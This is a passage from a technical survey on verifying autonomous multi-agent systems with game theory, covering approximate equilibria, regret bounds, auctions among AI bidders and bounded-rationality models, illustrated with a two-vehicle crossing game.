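per crossing on average, and it could earn 1 by always waiting. Vehicle 2 earns 1.88 and would earn only 0.01 by waiting. No vehicle can gain more than 0.11 by changing its strategy alone, so the profile is a 0.11-Nash equilibrium. Yet the probability of at least one collision in 100 crossings is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and over an endless run a collision is almost certain, meaning that it has probability one.

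Making ε smaller only delays the collision. If vehicle 1 wrongly goes with probability δ, then ε is 11δ and the first collision comes after 1/δ crossings on average. Over an endless run, "never both go" has probability one if δ = 0 but probability zero for any δ above zero. A temporal property can therefore hold with probability one in an exact equilibrium and with probability zero in profiles arbitrarily close to it.

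The property can also fail in an exact equilibrium. For a single play with the payoffs in the table, "never both go" passes A-Nash if the engineer considers only deterministic strategies, but fails if the vehicles may randomise, because they collide in 2.4% of plays in the symmetric equilibrium. Many trained networks sample their actions from a learned distribution, so a check limited to deterministic strategies doesn't cover them.

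Some quantities do change gradually. If one vehicle's probability of going changes by δ in a single play, the collision probability changes by at most δ, and each vehicle's expected payoff changes by at most 12δ because payoffs range from −10 to 2. If the change occurs in each of n rounds, the probability of at least one collision changes by at most nδ. This bound is useful as long as n is much smaller than 1/δ.

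The collision probability in a single play also changes gradually with ε. In the 0.11-equilibrium with the highest collision probability, both vehicles go with the same probability p, slightly above 2/13. Each could gain p(13p − 2) by always waiting. This gain reaches 0.11 at p = 0.197, where the vehicles collide in 3.9% of plays, compared with 2.4% in the worst exact equilibrium. The requirement "at most 5% of single crossings end in a collision" therefore holds in every 0.11-equilibrium.

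The meaning of ε also depends on how the engineer defines the payoff. Suppose each vehicle's payoff is the probability that it avoids a collision in all 100 crossings. With its 1% error rate, vehicle 1 scores 37% when it could score 100% by always waiting, so ε rises from 0.11 to 0.63. With such payoffs, rare errors can raise ε substantially, but only if they harm the agent's own goal. These payoffs also don't exclude bad equilibria, such as the one in which both vehicles always wait and neither crosses.

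### Checking the trained strategies themselves

The best reply to these objections is to check the strategies the agents have actually learned instead of reasoning about equilibria they might play. The engineer then doesn't have to assume that the agents play an equilibrium or that they all chose the same one.

The engineer, who has the strategies, could also check φ directly on the runs they produce, without any game theory. Solving Is-NE helps predict whether the behaviour will last. If φ holds but one company could earn much more by changing its agent's strategy, that company has a reason to retrain the agent, and φ may then fail. If no company can gain much, the present behaviour is more likely to continue.

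Checking a given profile also takes less computation than searching all equilibria. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* gives polynomial-time methods for four of the five kinds of payoff it studies, including average payoffs. Players in these games take turns and use deterministic strategies. In *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026) study games with randomised strategies and a fixed number of steps. They prove that checking for a Nash equilibrium in these games is EXPTIME-complete, which means that the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the input.

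Checking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium is only in PSPACE, even though it is a stricter requirement than a Nash equilibrium. A program can do much of the subgame-perfect check in parallel, whereas a Nash check has steps that must run in sequence. A check that gives an engineer assurance about punishments may therefore take less computation than one that ignores them.

All of these results require each strategy to be expressed as a small finite-state machine. A large neural network would correspond to a machine far too big to write down, so for learned strategies researchers use samples to estimate how much an agent could gain by deviating.

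### Adding punishments to a learned profile

*Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) presents an early method of this kind. Each agent has its own specification, and its payoff is the probability of satisfying it. The method first trains the agents together, as if they were cooperating, and ranks the resulting profiles by average payoff. It then goes through the profiles in order and checks how well each agent could do if it deviated and all the others switched to punishing it. If no agent could gain more than ε, the method returns the profile with the punishments added. With a probability that the user chooses in advance, any profile it returns is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

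One example has four cars at an intersection. The black car wants to cross before the green and orange cars, and each of those wants to cross before the black car. The blue car wants to cross before the black car and stay a car's length ahead of the other two. The other three cars could all succeed if the black car never moved. The method rejects this strategy profile because the black car can slip into the gap behind the blue car, and the others can't prevent it. It instead finds an equilibrium in which the blue and black cars succeed.

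Jothimurugan and colleagues compared the new method with a learning method designed for cooperating agents, which has no equilibrium guarantee. On four intersection tasks, the cooperative method produced profiles in which some agent could raise its probability of success by an average of 20 to 51 percentage points by changing only its own strategy. On a fifth task, with five cars, it did not finish within 24 hours. With the new method, the average gain was at most one percentage point on all five tasks. These gains were estimated by training a best reply for each agent, so the true gain is larger if training missed a better reply. The defended versions of KataGo had the same problem with attackers nobody had trained yet.

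The method certifies the trained strategies only after it adds punishments to every agent, because without them the strategies usually aren't near equilibrium. An engineer can't add punishments to another company's robotaxi.

Accidental deviations also trigger punishment. An agent starts punishing as soon as another agent deviates from the agreed action, and it doesn't switch back. If each of four cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a wrong move at each step, punishment begins in 18% of 50-step runs. The proof is still correct because the strategies it covers never deviate by accident.

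### Learning an equilibrium from samples

He and Parker (2026), in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, offer a newer guarantee for two-player games with simultaneous moves. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the output meets its guarantee with a probability chosen in advance, such as 95%. The learner knows the payoffs and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. It samples the game until its estimates are accurate enough, and then does one of two things:

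- It returns an ε-Nash equilibrium. If the game has an exact equilibrium, the total payoff is at most ε below that of the best one.
- It reports that the game has no exact equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the current state.

A property holds trivially in "all" equilibria when a game has none, and the second output addresses this problem. In all ten runs on a test game without an exact equilibrium, the learner correctly reported that there was none. In another such game it returned an ε-equilibrium instead, which the guarantee allows.

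Up to logarithmic factors, the number of sample runs is at most proportional to

R²H⁴|S|²|A| / (pε²),

where R is the largest payoff per step, H the number of steps, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of joint actions. The probability p measures how reliably the learner can reach the situation that is hardest to reach. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by 16, and halving ε multiplies it by 4. In He and Parker's experiments, the actual number of samples grew at almost exactly these rates. The test games were tiny, but one about merging traffic still needed 6.9 million sample runs, and one about delayed coordination needed 43 million.

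The experiments used values of ε such as 0.1, with payoffs of at most 1 per step. Dividing the payoffs in the crossing game by 10 puts them on that scale. The guarantee would then allow a profile in which vehicle 2 always goes and vehicle 1 wrongly goes in 4% of single plays, because vehicle 1 could gain only 0.044 by correcting its errors and the total payoff is only 0.092 below the best. In the tests, the learned strategies did better than the guarantee requires and matched the best equilibrium's payoff whenever that payoff was finite. But an engineer who relies on the guarantee alone would have to accept a collision rate of 4%.

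The certificate also covers only a pair of strategies designed together, and this limit matters more for agents trained elsewhere. A single learner controls both players while it explores, then computes a strategy for each. If the other vehicle runs a network that another company trained, the certificate doesn't cover that network's strategy.

### Agents that reason about each other

If the counterparts can reason, they might reach an equilibrium by themselves. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that language models can do so in repeated games without special training. In Kang's model, an agent starts with a list of strategies that its opponent might be using and a probability for each. After every round, it updates these probabilities, draws one strategy at random according to them, and plays a best reply to it. As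 evidence accumulates, the draw almost always gives the true strategy or one that calls for the same reply.

Kang proves that, with probability one, play eventually comes within ε of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game and stays there. The main assumptions are that the opponent's true strategy is on the list and that the evidence eventually rules out alternatives that would call for a different reply. The theorem also excludes games in which every player can be worse off committing to any fixed action than facing a hostile opponent. The crossing game isn't one of these, because vehicle 1 earns 2 if it commits to going and vehicle 2 gives its best reply, whereas a hostile vehicle 2 could hold it to 2/13.

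Kang tested the idea on five repeated games, each between two copies of Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, and reports that the results confirm the theory. But the researchers supplied the list of possible strategies, and a program found the best reply by simulating them. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the model combined with this procedure than for the model alone.

The theorem leaves several gaps for a verifier. It doesn't bound how long convergence takes, so vehicles that converge after a thousand rounds may have collided many times before that, and a safety property covers those rounds too. It also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. A network that misbehaves only after one rare sequence of moves probably isn't on anyone's list of possible strategies, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

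Even after convergence, closeness to an equilibrium doesn't protect temporal properties. Kang measures the distance between two ways of playing, μ and ν, as

d(μ, ν) = Σₜ 2⁻ᵗ · max |μ(E) − ν(E)|,

where the maximum is over all events E that are settled by round t. Differences that first show up in round 20 or later add less than two millionths to the distance. Compare the exact equilibrium, in which vehicle 2 always goes and vehicle 1 always waits, with the version in which vehicle 1 wrongly goes 1% of the time. The distance between them is only 0.02, although a collision never happens in the first and is almost certain in the second.

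The agents' beliefs also become accurate only for situations that arise. Suppose two vehicles take turns, and each wrongly believes that the other would wait after a missed turn. Nothing corrects these beliefs as long as neither vehicle misses a turn. If a pedestrian then holds up one vehicle on its turn, both may go in the next round.

Kang also considers a simpler rule, in which each agent predicts the other's next move and plays its best reply to that prediction. If all agents follow this rule deterministically and learn to predict each other, they eventually play an exact equilibrium of the single-round game in every round. At the crossing, one vehicle would go and the other would wait. But two robotaxis with the same deterministic software and mirror-image views of the crossing must choose the same action in every round. They both go when each predicts that the other will wait, and both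 wait when each predicts that the other will go. The theorem doesn't apply because they never learn to predict each other, and the vehicles either crash or stand still.

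## Guarantees that need only low regret

A property such as "never both go" can fail almost surely even when play is very close to an equilibrium. But some guarantees about average cost hold even if the agents never reach an equilibrium, as long as each does almost as well as it would have done by repeating any one fixed action. If the agents do worse than that, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the shortfall.

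### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

Researchers call this shortfall regret. Over T rounds, agent i's average regret is

rᵢ = max_a (1/T) Σₜ [Cᵢ(s(t)) − Cᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(t))],

where s(t) lists the actions that all agents took in round t, s₋ᵢ(t) is the same list without agent i's action, and Cᵢ is agent i's cost. With payoffs instead of costs, the two terms swap places.

Anyone with a record of play and the payoffs can compute regret without knowing the agents' strategies. Suppose that in 1,000 rounds at the crossing, vehicle 1 goes alone 500 times, vehicle 2 goes alone 450 times, both wait 45 times and they crash 5 times. Vehicle 1 earns 1,400. It would have earned 455 by always waiting and lost 3,460 by always going. Its average regret is therefore (455 − 1,400) / 1,000 = −0.945, despite the five crashes.

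A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions in which no agent would do better, on average, by committing to a fixed action in advance. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that agents have no regret exactly when the frequencies of their joint actions form such an equilibrium. For example, if the two vehicles take turns, each earns 1.5 per round, whereas it would earn 0.5 by always waiting and −4 by always going. No Nash equilibrium of the single-round game produces these frequencies, because players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so a guarantee for coarse correlated equilibria covers more behaviour than one for Nash equilibria.

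An agent can achieve low regret without knowing the others' goals. The exponential weights algorithm chooses each action with probability proportional to (1 + ε)^(U/h), where U is the total payoff the action would have earned so far and payoffs range from 0 to h. With k actions and a suitable ε, its expected average regret over T rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / T), whatever the other agents do.

### From low regret to low average cost

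Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, identified a class of games in which low regret keeps the total cost down. Let C(s) be the sum of all agents' costs in outcome s. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes s and s\*,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ C(s\*) + μ C(s).

The left side adds up what each agent's cost would be if it alone switched from its action in s to its action in s\*. In a game with small λ and μ, agents can't raise one another's costs by much.

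Now let s\* be the outcome with the lowest total cost, and suppose μ is below 1. By the definition of regret, agent i's average cost is at most rᵢ more than it would have paid by always playing sᵢ\*. Adding this up over all agents gives

(1/T) Σₜ C(s(t)) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ(t)) + Σᵢ rᵢ.

Applying smoothness in every round gives

(1/T) Σₜ C(s(t)) ≤ λ C(s\*) + μ (1/T) Σₜ C(s(t)) + Σᵢ rᵢ.

Moving the μ term to the left and dividing by 1 − μ gives the bound:

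average total cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s\*) + (Σᵢ rᵢ)/(1 − μ).

The bound holds for any sequence of actions, whatever produced it. It also covers a network that learned the wrong goal, as long as the engineer computes the network's regret with the costs in the bound, so that the wrong goal shows up as extra regret. Roughgarden attributes this robustness to the proof using rationality only once, when it compares each agent's action with that agent's part in the optimum.

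The best-known examples are affine congestion games. Each agent chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and a road with x users costs each of them ax + b, where a and b aren't negative. Suppose x drivers use a road now and x\* would use it in the optimum. A driver who switched to its optimal route would find at most x + 1 users on that road, so the x\* drivers would pay at most x\*(a(x + 1) + b) there. For whole numbers,

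x\*(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)x\*² + (1/3)x².

Applying this to every road shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. The average total travel time is therefore at most 2.5 times the optimum plus 1.5 times the summed regret. If 100 drivers could get to work in 2,000 minutes altogether and each has an average regret of one minute, their total travel time averages at most 5,150 minutes.

The factor 2.5 can't be improved. Kesselheim's lecture notes *Price of Anarchy* (2020) give an example with four drivers and three places. If every driver takes a direct road, each has a cost of 1, for a total of 4. In one equilibrium, they all detour through the third place and no driver gains by switching back alone, but the total cost is 10, which is 2.5 times as high.

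The bound can also hold when agents are replaced during play. In *Learning in Games* (Foster, Li and colleagues, 2016), a new agent may replace an old one in any round with some probability. Each agent then needs low regret compared with a sequence of actions that switches from time to time, because the best fixed action may change when the other agents change. The regret allowed grows with the number of switches, so the guarantee is weaker when turnover is faster.

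### Auctions among AI agents

A similar argument works for first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) gives a simple version. Welfare here is the bidders' profits plus the seller's revenue, which equals the winner's value for the item.

Suppose the same bidders compete repeatedly, and the one with the highest value, v, could have always bid v/2. That bid would have earned v/2 whenever it won, and whenever it would have lost, the price was at least v/2, so in every round it would have earned at least v/2 minus the price. If this bidder has regret r, it therefore earned on average at least v/2 minus the average price, minus r. Every other bidder could have bid zero and lost nothing, so its average loss was at most its own regret. Welfare also includes the seller's revenue, which equals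 the price, so average welfare is at least v/2 minus the summed regret.

Replacing v/2 with a well-chosen random bid improves the factor from 1/2 to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the highest value is $100 and three bidders each have an average regret of $1, average welfare is at least about $60. In this argument, each bidder's value stays fixed across rounds, but Roughgarden and colleagues cite later work that covers values redrawn each round.

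*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which bidders' values normally change. AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt, and the winner collects a reward that depends on the quality of its answer. An agent's value for a prompt is its expected reward minus the cost of answering.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that 63% is too pessimistic for such markets because several models are often nearly as good as the best one. If at least two agents always value the prompt at a fraction α or more of the average highest value, equilibrium welfare is at least

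1 − 1/e + α/e

of the optimum. For α = 0.5, that is 82%. The guarantee is weaker if the competition sometimes disappears. Suppose a given number of agents reach 90% of the average highest value on 90% of prompts. With two such agents the bound stays at about 63%, but it rises to 74% with four and 84% with sixteen. A platform can create competition by entering a model of its own.

These better figures apply to Bayes–Nash equilibria, in which every agent bids optimally given the others' strategies and the distribution of values. The proof uses the equilibrium assumption a second time to show that competition keeps the winning bid high, so it doesn't automatically extend to agents with low regret. For trained bidders known only to have low regret, the safer figure is still 63% minus their regret.

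### Collisions under a bound on averages

The smoothness bound is useless at the crossing because one vehicle can impose such a large cost on the other. Count each vehicle's cost as 2 minus its payoff, so that the best outcomes have a total cost of 1. Let s be the outcome in which only vehicle 2 goes, and s\* the one in which only vehicle 1 goes. If vehicle 1 alone switched from s to its action in s\*, it would crash, and its cost would be 12. If vehicle 2 alone switched, both would wait, and its cost would be 2. These two costs add up to 14, while s and s\* each have a total cost of 1, so λ + μ must be at least 14. The best available bound is then more than 13 times the optimum, but the total cost is only 4 times the optimum even if neither vehicle ever moves.

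Regret does limit crashes directly, but not by much. Let x be the fraction of rounds with a crash, and let a and b be the fractions in which vehicle 1 and vehicle 2 go alone. By always waiting, vehicle 1 would have gained 11 in each crash and lost 2 each time it went alone, so 11x − 2a ≤ r₁. Likewise, 11x − 2b ≤ r₂. Since a + b is at most 1 − x, adding the two gives

x ≤ (2 + r₁ + r₂)/24.

Vehicles with no regret can therefore crash in one round out of twelve, for example if in every 24 rounds they crash twice and each goes alone 11 times. That is more than three times the crash rate in the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

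Average cost can also hide rare crashes. In Kesselheim's version of chicken, a crash costs each driver 100, and in the symmetric equilibrium each drives on with probability 1/100. The total cost is about twice the optimum, but crashes account for only 1% of the total. The rest is mostly time lost when both drivers stop.

An agent can cause damage while learning, before its regret becomes small. Suppose vehicle 1 always goes, and vehicle 2 uses exponential weights tuned for 1,000 rounds, starting with equal probabilities for both actions. Vehicle 2 learns to yield, but it crashes about 29 times on average while learning.

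### Networks that have stopped learning

The guarantee for exponential weights depends on the algorithm continuing to adjust and to randomise. Hartline proves that any deterministic learner can be forced to have an average regret of at least 1/2 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. An opponent who can predict the learner's action each round does this by making that action pay 0 and all the others pay 1.

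A released network usually has fixed weights. Its memory of earlier rounds might let it adapt as the exponential weights algorithm does, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that. For example, a frozen network that always goes has no regret against vehicles that always yield, but its regret is 11 per round against a vehicle that always goes. To use the bound, an engineer therefore has to measure the network's regret against the opponents it meets, and measure it again when they change.

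A bidder's regret is harder to measure because outsiders don't know what the item is worth to the bidder. Hartline describes a method that finds every combination of value and regret consistent with a bidder's record, then picks the one with the least regret. Suppose the highest rival bid is always $4. An agent that always bids $6 has a regret of almost $2 or more, whatever the item is worth to it, because it could have won for just over $4. An agent that always bids $3 has no regret if the item is worth $4 to it, but a regret of almost $6 if it is worth $10. The method would report zero for the second agent, which is a lower limit on its regret. The welfare bound needs an upper limit, so the owner has to disclose the agent's values or let testers set them.

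### Manipulating a low-regret learner

An opponent can exploit the way many low-regret algorithms learn. A learner is mean-based if it rarely plays an action that has done clearly worse than another so far. Formally, if an action's total payoff so far is more than γT below that of the best action, the learner plays it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. Exponential weights is mean-based when suitably tuned.

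*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) constructs a game in which an attacker profits from this. The table lists the attacker's payoff first and uses 0.1 for the paper's small positive number.

| Payoffs (attacker, learner) | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the attacker had to announce its strategy to a rational opponent, it could earn at most 0. If it played Bottom more than half the time, the opponent would choose Mid and the attacker would lose 2. If it played Bottom half the time or less, no reply would give the attacker more than 0 on average. Economists call the most a player can earn this way its Stackelberg value.

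Against a mean-based learner, the attacker instead plays Top for the first half of the rounds and Bottom for the second. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest running total:

| Rounds | Attacker plays | Learner plays | Final running totals for Left, Mid, Right | Attacker earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
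| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

Mid is the best reply to Bottom from round 501 on, but its losses in the first half keep its total below Right's until the very end. The attacker earns 0.9 per round.

This attack needs a learner with at least three actions. Deng and colleagues prove that against a learner with only two, as at the crossing, no strategy earns the attacker more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. But a vehicle can still get that value, 2 per round, by always going, because a low-regret opponent learns to yield to it.

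### Swap regret

Swap regret, a stronger kind of regret, reveals the attack. It measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing each of its actions with another one every time it played that action. In the example, the learner played Right in 450 rounds, always against Bottom. Playing Mid in those rounds would have earned it 450 more, so its average swap regret is 0.45.

A learner with vanishing swap regret would move to Mid soon after it started playing Right, and the attacker would begin to lose 2 per round. Deng and colleagues prove that no attacker can average more than its Stackelberg value against such a learner in the long run. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, that action must be close to a best reply to the attacker's average behaviour, so the attacker could have done about as well by announcing that behaviour.

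Low swap regret may not keep the attacker's payoff close to its Stackelberg value if the learner gains little by choosing correctly. Hartline gives a game in which the attacker has a Stackelberg value of 0 but can earn r/ε per round against a learner with swap regret r, where ε is the most the learner can gain by choosing correctly. If ε is 0.01, a swap regret of only 0.005 lets the attacker earn 0.5 per round.

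Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-Based Algorithms*, object to calling mean-based learners exploitable and prefer "predictable". They show that the learner in Deng and colleagues' game need not suffer ordinary regret. In the example, the learner earns 0 in total, and no fixed action would have earned it more. It would also earn 0 if the attacker announced its best strategy, so the attack leaves it no worse off. In some other games, both sides benefit from the learner's predictability. But Durmann and Kleber accept that mean-based learners seem to have trouble with the stronger kinds of regret.

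An agent can still lose a lot by being predictable. In a pricing game that Hartline describes, a seller facing a mean-based buyer can take everything the buyer would have gained from trade. The seller starts with low prices so that the buyer learns to bid high, and then raises the prices.

Such attacks don't necessarily violate the bound on total cost. In the example, the attacker has no regret either, because always playing Bottom against the same replies would also have earned it 900. The 1,000 rounds therefore form a coarse correlated equilibrium, and any smoothness bound for the game would apply to them. An engineer who cares only about total cost can accept a mean-based learner, but one who must protect a particular agent's payoff needs that agent to have low swap regret.

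## Replacing perfect rationality with models of bounded rationality

Low regret limits how much a counterpart loses through its mistakes, but not which mistakes it makes. Economists built models of bounded rationality to predict the mistakes of people, whose play in experiments departs from equilibrium in fairly regular ways. If one of these models also described trained policies, a verifier could calculate a collision rate without assuming that the counterpart is rational.

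### Quantal response equilibrium

A player who follows quantal response chooses better actions more often, but not always. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995. In its usual form, the player chooses action a with probability

e^{λU(a)} / Σ_b e^{λU(b)},

where U(a) is the action's expected payoff given how the others play, and λ measures the player's precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random. As λ grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best action. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds in this way to the probabilities with which the others really act.

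At the crossing, going earns 2 − 13q more than waiting if the other vehicle goes with probability q. A vehicle therefore goes with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^{−λ(2 − 13q)}).

In the symmetric equilibrium, both vehicles go with the same probability (p = q), which is 0.242 at λ = 1. Going then earns 1.14 less than waiting, and 1/(1 + e^{1.14}) is 0.242. But at the same λ there is also an equilibrium in which vehicle 1 goes in 88% of plays and vehicle 2 in only 0.008%. The vehicles collide in 5.8% of plays in the symmetric equilibrium and in 0.007% in the other.

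| λ | Collisions, symmetric equilibrium | Collisions, asymmetric equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | None exists |
| 1 | 5.8% | 0.007%, or 1 in 14,000 |
| 2 | 4.2% | 1 in 2.3 billion |
| No limit | 2.4% | 0 |

So the answer again depends on which equilibrium the agents play, and at λ = 1 it changes by a factor of more than 800 between equilibria. This dependence disappears only when the vehicles are very imprecise. Below a λ of about 0.35, the symmetric equilibrium is the only one, and the vehicles collide in at least 10% of plays.

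A verifier can still bound the risk of a collision without knowing which equilibrium the vehicles are playing. If both vehicles have the same λ, and it is at least 1, the probability of a collision in a single play is at most 5.8%. This guarantee can't extend to an endless run, because every action has a nonzero probability at any finite λ. Even in the asymmetric equilibrium at λ = 1, the probability of at least one collision reaches 50% after about 10,000 plays.

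The model is more useful when the engineer controls vehicle 1 and vehicle 2 knows its strategy, because the engineer then doesn't have to choose an equilibrium. In the synthesized strategy, vehicle 1 goes with probability 16%. A perfectly rational vehicle 2 always waits, because waiting earns 0.08 more. At λ = 1, a difference of 0.08 hardly matters, so vehicle 2 goes in 48% of plays and the two collide in 7.7%. If vehicle 1 always goes, vehicle 2 loses 11 by going too, and at the same λ it does so once in 60,000 plays. The calculation quantifies the benefit of preferring strategies that make the counterpart's best action much better for it than the alternatives.

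### Level-k reasoning

Level-k models describe a different kind of error, in which a player calculates correctly but assumes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than it does. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the others at all. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on.

If a level-0 vehicle goes half the time, a level-1 vehicle averages −4 against it by going and 0.5 by waiting, so it waits. A level-2 vehicle expects the other vehicle to wait, so it goes. The pattern continues, with odd levels waiting and even levels going.

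A level-1 vehicle and a level-2 vehicle therefore always get through the crossing without crashing or getting stuck. Two level-1 vehicles wait forever, and two level-2 vehicles always collide. Suppose half of all vehicles are at level 1 and half at level 2. If they meet at random, a quarter of the meetings end in a crash and a quarter in a standstill. If each vehicle meets only copies of itself, every meeting ends in a crash or a standstill.

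For a verifier, the covered set is a single strategy. If vehicle 2 is certain to be at an odd level, vehicle 1 can always go and will never crash. But this also depends on how level 0 behaves. If level 0 went in 10% of plays instead of 50%, level 1 would go and level 2 would wait, so a proof based on the wrong level 0 would lead vehicle 1 to take the wrong action.

Copies of one model seem to cluster at one level. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 language model. In one game, players name a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Copies of one Qwen model gave nearly the same guess, whereas people's guesses spread over several levels. The largest model answered 44.44 at every setting of the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. In general, a higher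 temperature only widened the cluster around one guess.

The models also didn't adjust as a game went on. In a ten-round game about paying into a common pot, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contribution rose slightly at every model size. Two level-2 vehicles that didn't adjust would keep colliding every round. However, Qwen 2.5 is an old family of small models, and Teo cites a benchmark in which stronger models change their play in a known last round.

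Newer models can reason at whatever level someone asks for. To evaluate this, Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, first had to find games in which players at different levels act differently, because in many games they don't. When two players divide a pile of items, for example, a level-1 player claims whatever level 0 leaves, so a level-2 player claims the same items as level 0. Similarly, levels 1 and 3 both wait at the crossing. A verifier who cares only about this crossing needn't tell them apart, but a test based on it would poorly predict the same agent's behaviour in another game.

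Zhang and Sarkar built four games in which each level of reasoning up to 9 or 10 calls for a different action, and told each model how deeply its opponent reasoned. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the model and the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54%, but was within one level in at least 91%. Its best replies were correct, but it took the wrong number of steps when it erred. Being one level off is a small error in most games, but at the crossing it changes "wait" to "go".

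In a second test, the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its earlier moves. When those moves were least noisy, the models were right in 81% to 91% of trials in a game about requesting money, but in under 3% in a bargaining game. Robotaxis that meet on a street must also infer how deeply the other one reasons, since nobody tells them. A counterpart's level therefore seems to be more a product of what the counterpart believes about its opponent than a fixed trait that a verifier could measure once.

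### Limits on memory and precision

An agent may also fall short of perfect rationality because it has too little memory to carry out the best strategy, or can't randomise with the very small probabilities that strategy needs. *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) puts these limits on the controller, the agent the engineer builds, and lets its opponent use any strategy. The players move simultaneously, and the goals include everything LTL can express.

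The crossing shows why precision matters. Suppose vehicle 1's goal is for exactly one vehicle to go in some round before both ever go together. Vehicle 1 can go with a small probability ε in every round. If vehicle 2 never goes, vehicle 1 eventually goes alone. If vehicle 2 does go, vehicle 1 can fail only by going in the round when vehicle 2 first goes, which has probability ε. Vehicle 1 therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε.

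No strategy guarantees vehicle 1 a success probability of 1, because vehicle 2 can always go in the first round in which vehicle 1 might go. If the smallest positive probability vehicle 1 can use is 1/256, the best it can guarantee is 255/256, or 99.6%. If it can't randomise, it can't guarantee any probability above 0.

More memory wouldn't help vehicle 1 here, and Chatterjee proves this in general. If a controller with finite memory can achieve a goal with probability one, or arbitrarily close to it, so can a controller that looks only at the current state of the game. If the controller needs probability one and has only finite precision, it can also succeed by choosing with equal probability among the actions it uses in a given state. These theorems need no assumption about the counterpart, so they hold for any neural network but don't model its mistakes.

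Limits on the counterpart's memory can also help by making it predictable. Suppose vehicle 2 is a deterministic network that sees only the last three rounds. As long as vehicle 1 waits, there are only eight possible three-round histories, so at least one must have occurred twice by round 11. From then on vehicle 2 repeats itself, and vehicle 1 can predict each of its moves. If vehicle 2 waits anywhere in the cycle, vehicle 1 can go in that round without risk.

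This proof holds even if vehicle 2 is irrational or badly trained, but it fails if vehicle 2's input includes anything else that varies, such as a camera image. The waiting time also doubles with each extra round of memory, so a network that sees the last 20 rounds could take a million rounds to repeat a pattern.

### Free-energy equilibria

A trained policy also has habits, such as yielding only to white cars, and none of these three models represents them. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent with too many options to examine them all. It draws options at random, habitual ones more often, and accepts each with a probability that falls exponentially as the option's payoff drops further below a target. In a simulation with a million options, the effort this took depended on how choosy the agent was. The number of options does not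 by itself change the effort required.

Hyland et al., in *Free-Energy Equilibria*, extended this approach to games, and Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, a doctoral dissertation, develops it further. In a single play, each agent chooses the policy π that minimises

D(π ‖ π⁰) − β · E[u],

where π⁰ is the agent's habitual policy, u is its payoff and β is its precision. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A free-energy equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can reduce this quantity by changing its own policy alone. Hyland proves that each agent then chooses action a with probability proportional to

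π⁰(a) · e^{βu(a)},

where u(a) is the action's expected payoff. If the habit favours no action, this is quantal response with λ = β. As β grows without limit, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

If vehicle 1 always goes and vehicle 2 has β = 1 and no habit, vehicle 2 goes once in 60,000 plays. If its habit is to go 90% of the time, it goes once in 6,700. If its habit is to go 99.9999% of the time, it goes in 94% of plays, even though each crash lowers its payoff by 11. So unlike quantal response, the model allows errors with large losses to be common. A verifier who could show that the habitual rate of going never exceeds 90% would have a bound on collisions.

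There is reason to expect trained policies to take this form, because developers often train language models to earn reward while penalising them for moving away from the starting model, using the same divergence. The exact optimum of that training has Hyland's form, with the starting model as π⁰, though actual training only approximates it. Hyland also expects that such models of bounded rationality can describe many agents based on neural networks.

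The habit π⁰ has to come from a source other than the behaviour it explains. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and for any β, some π⁰ makes the model fit that policy perfectly. A model with a freely chosen habit therefore rules out none of these policies, and assuming it adds nothing to a proof.

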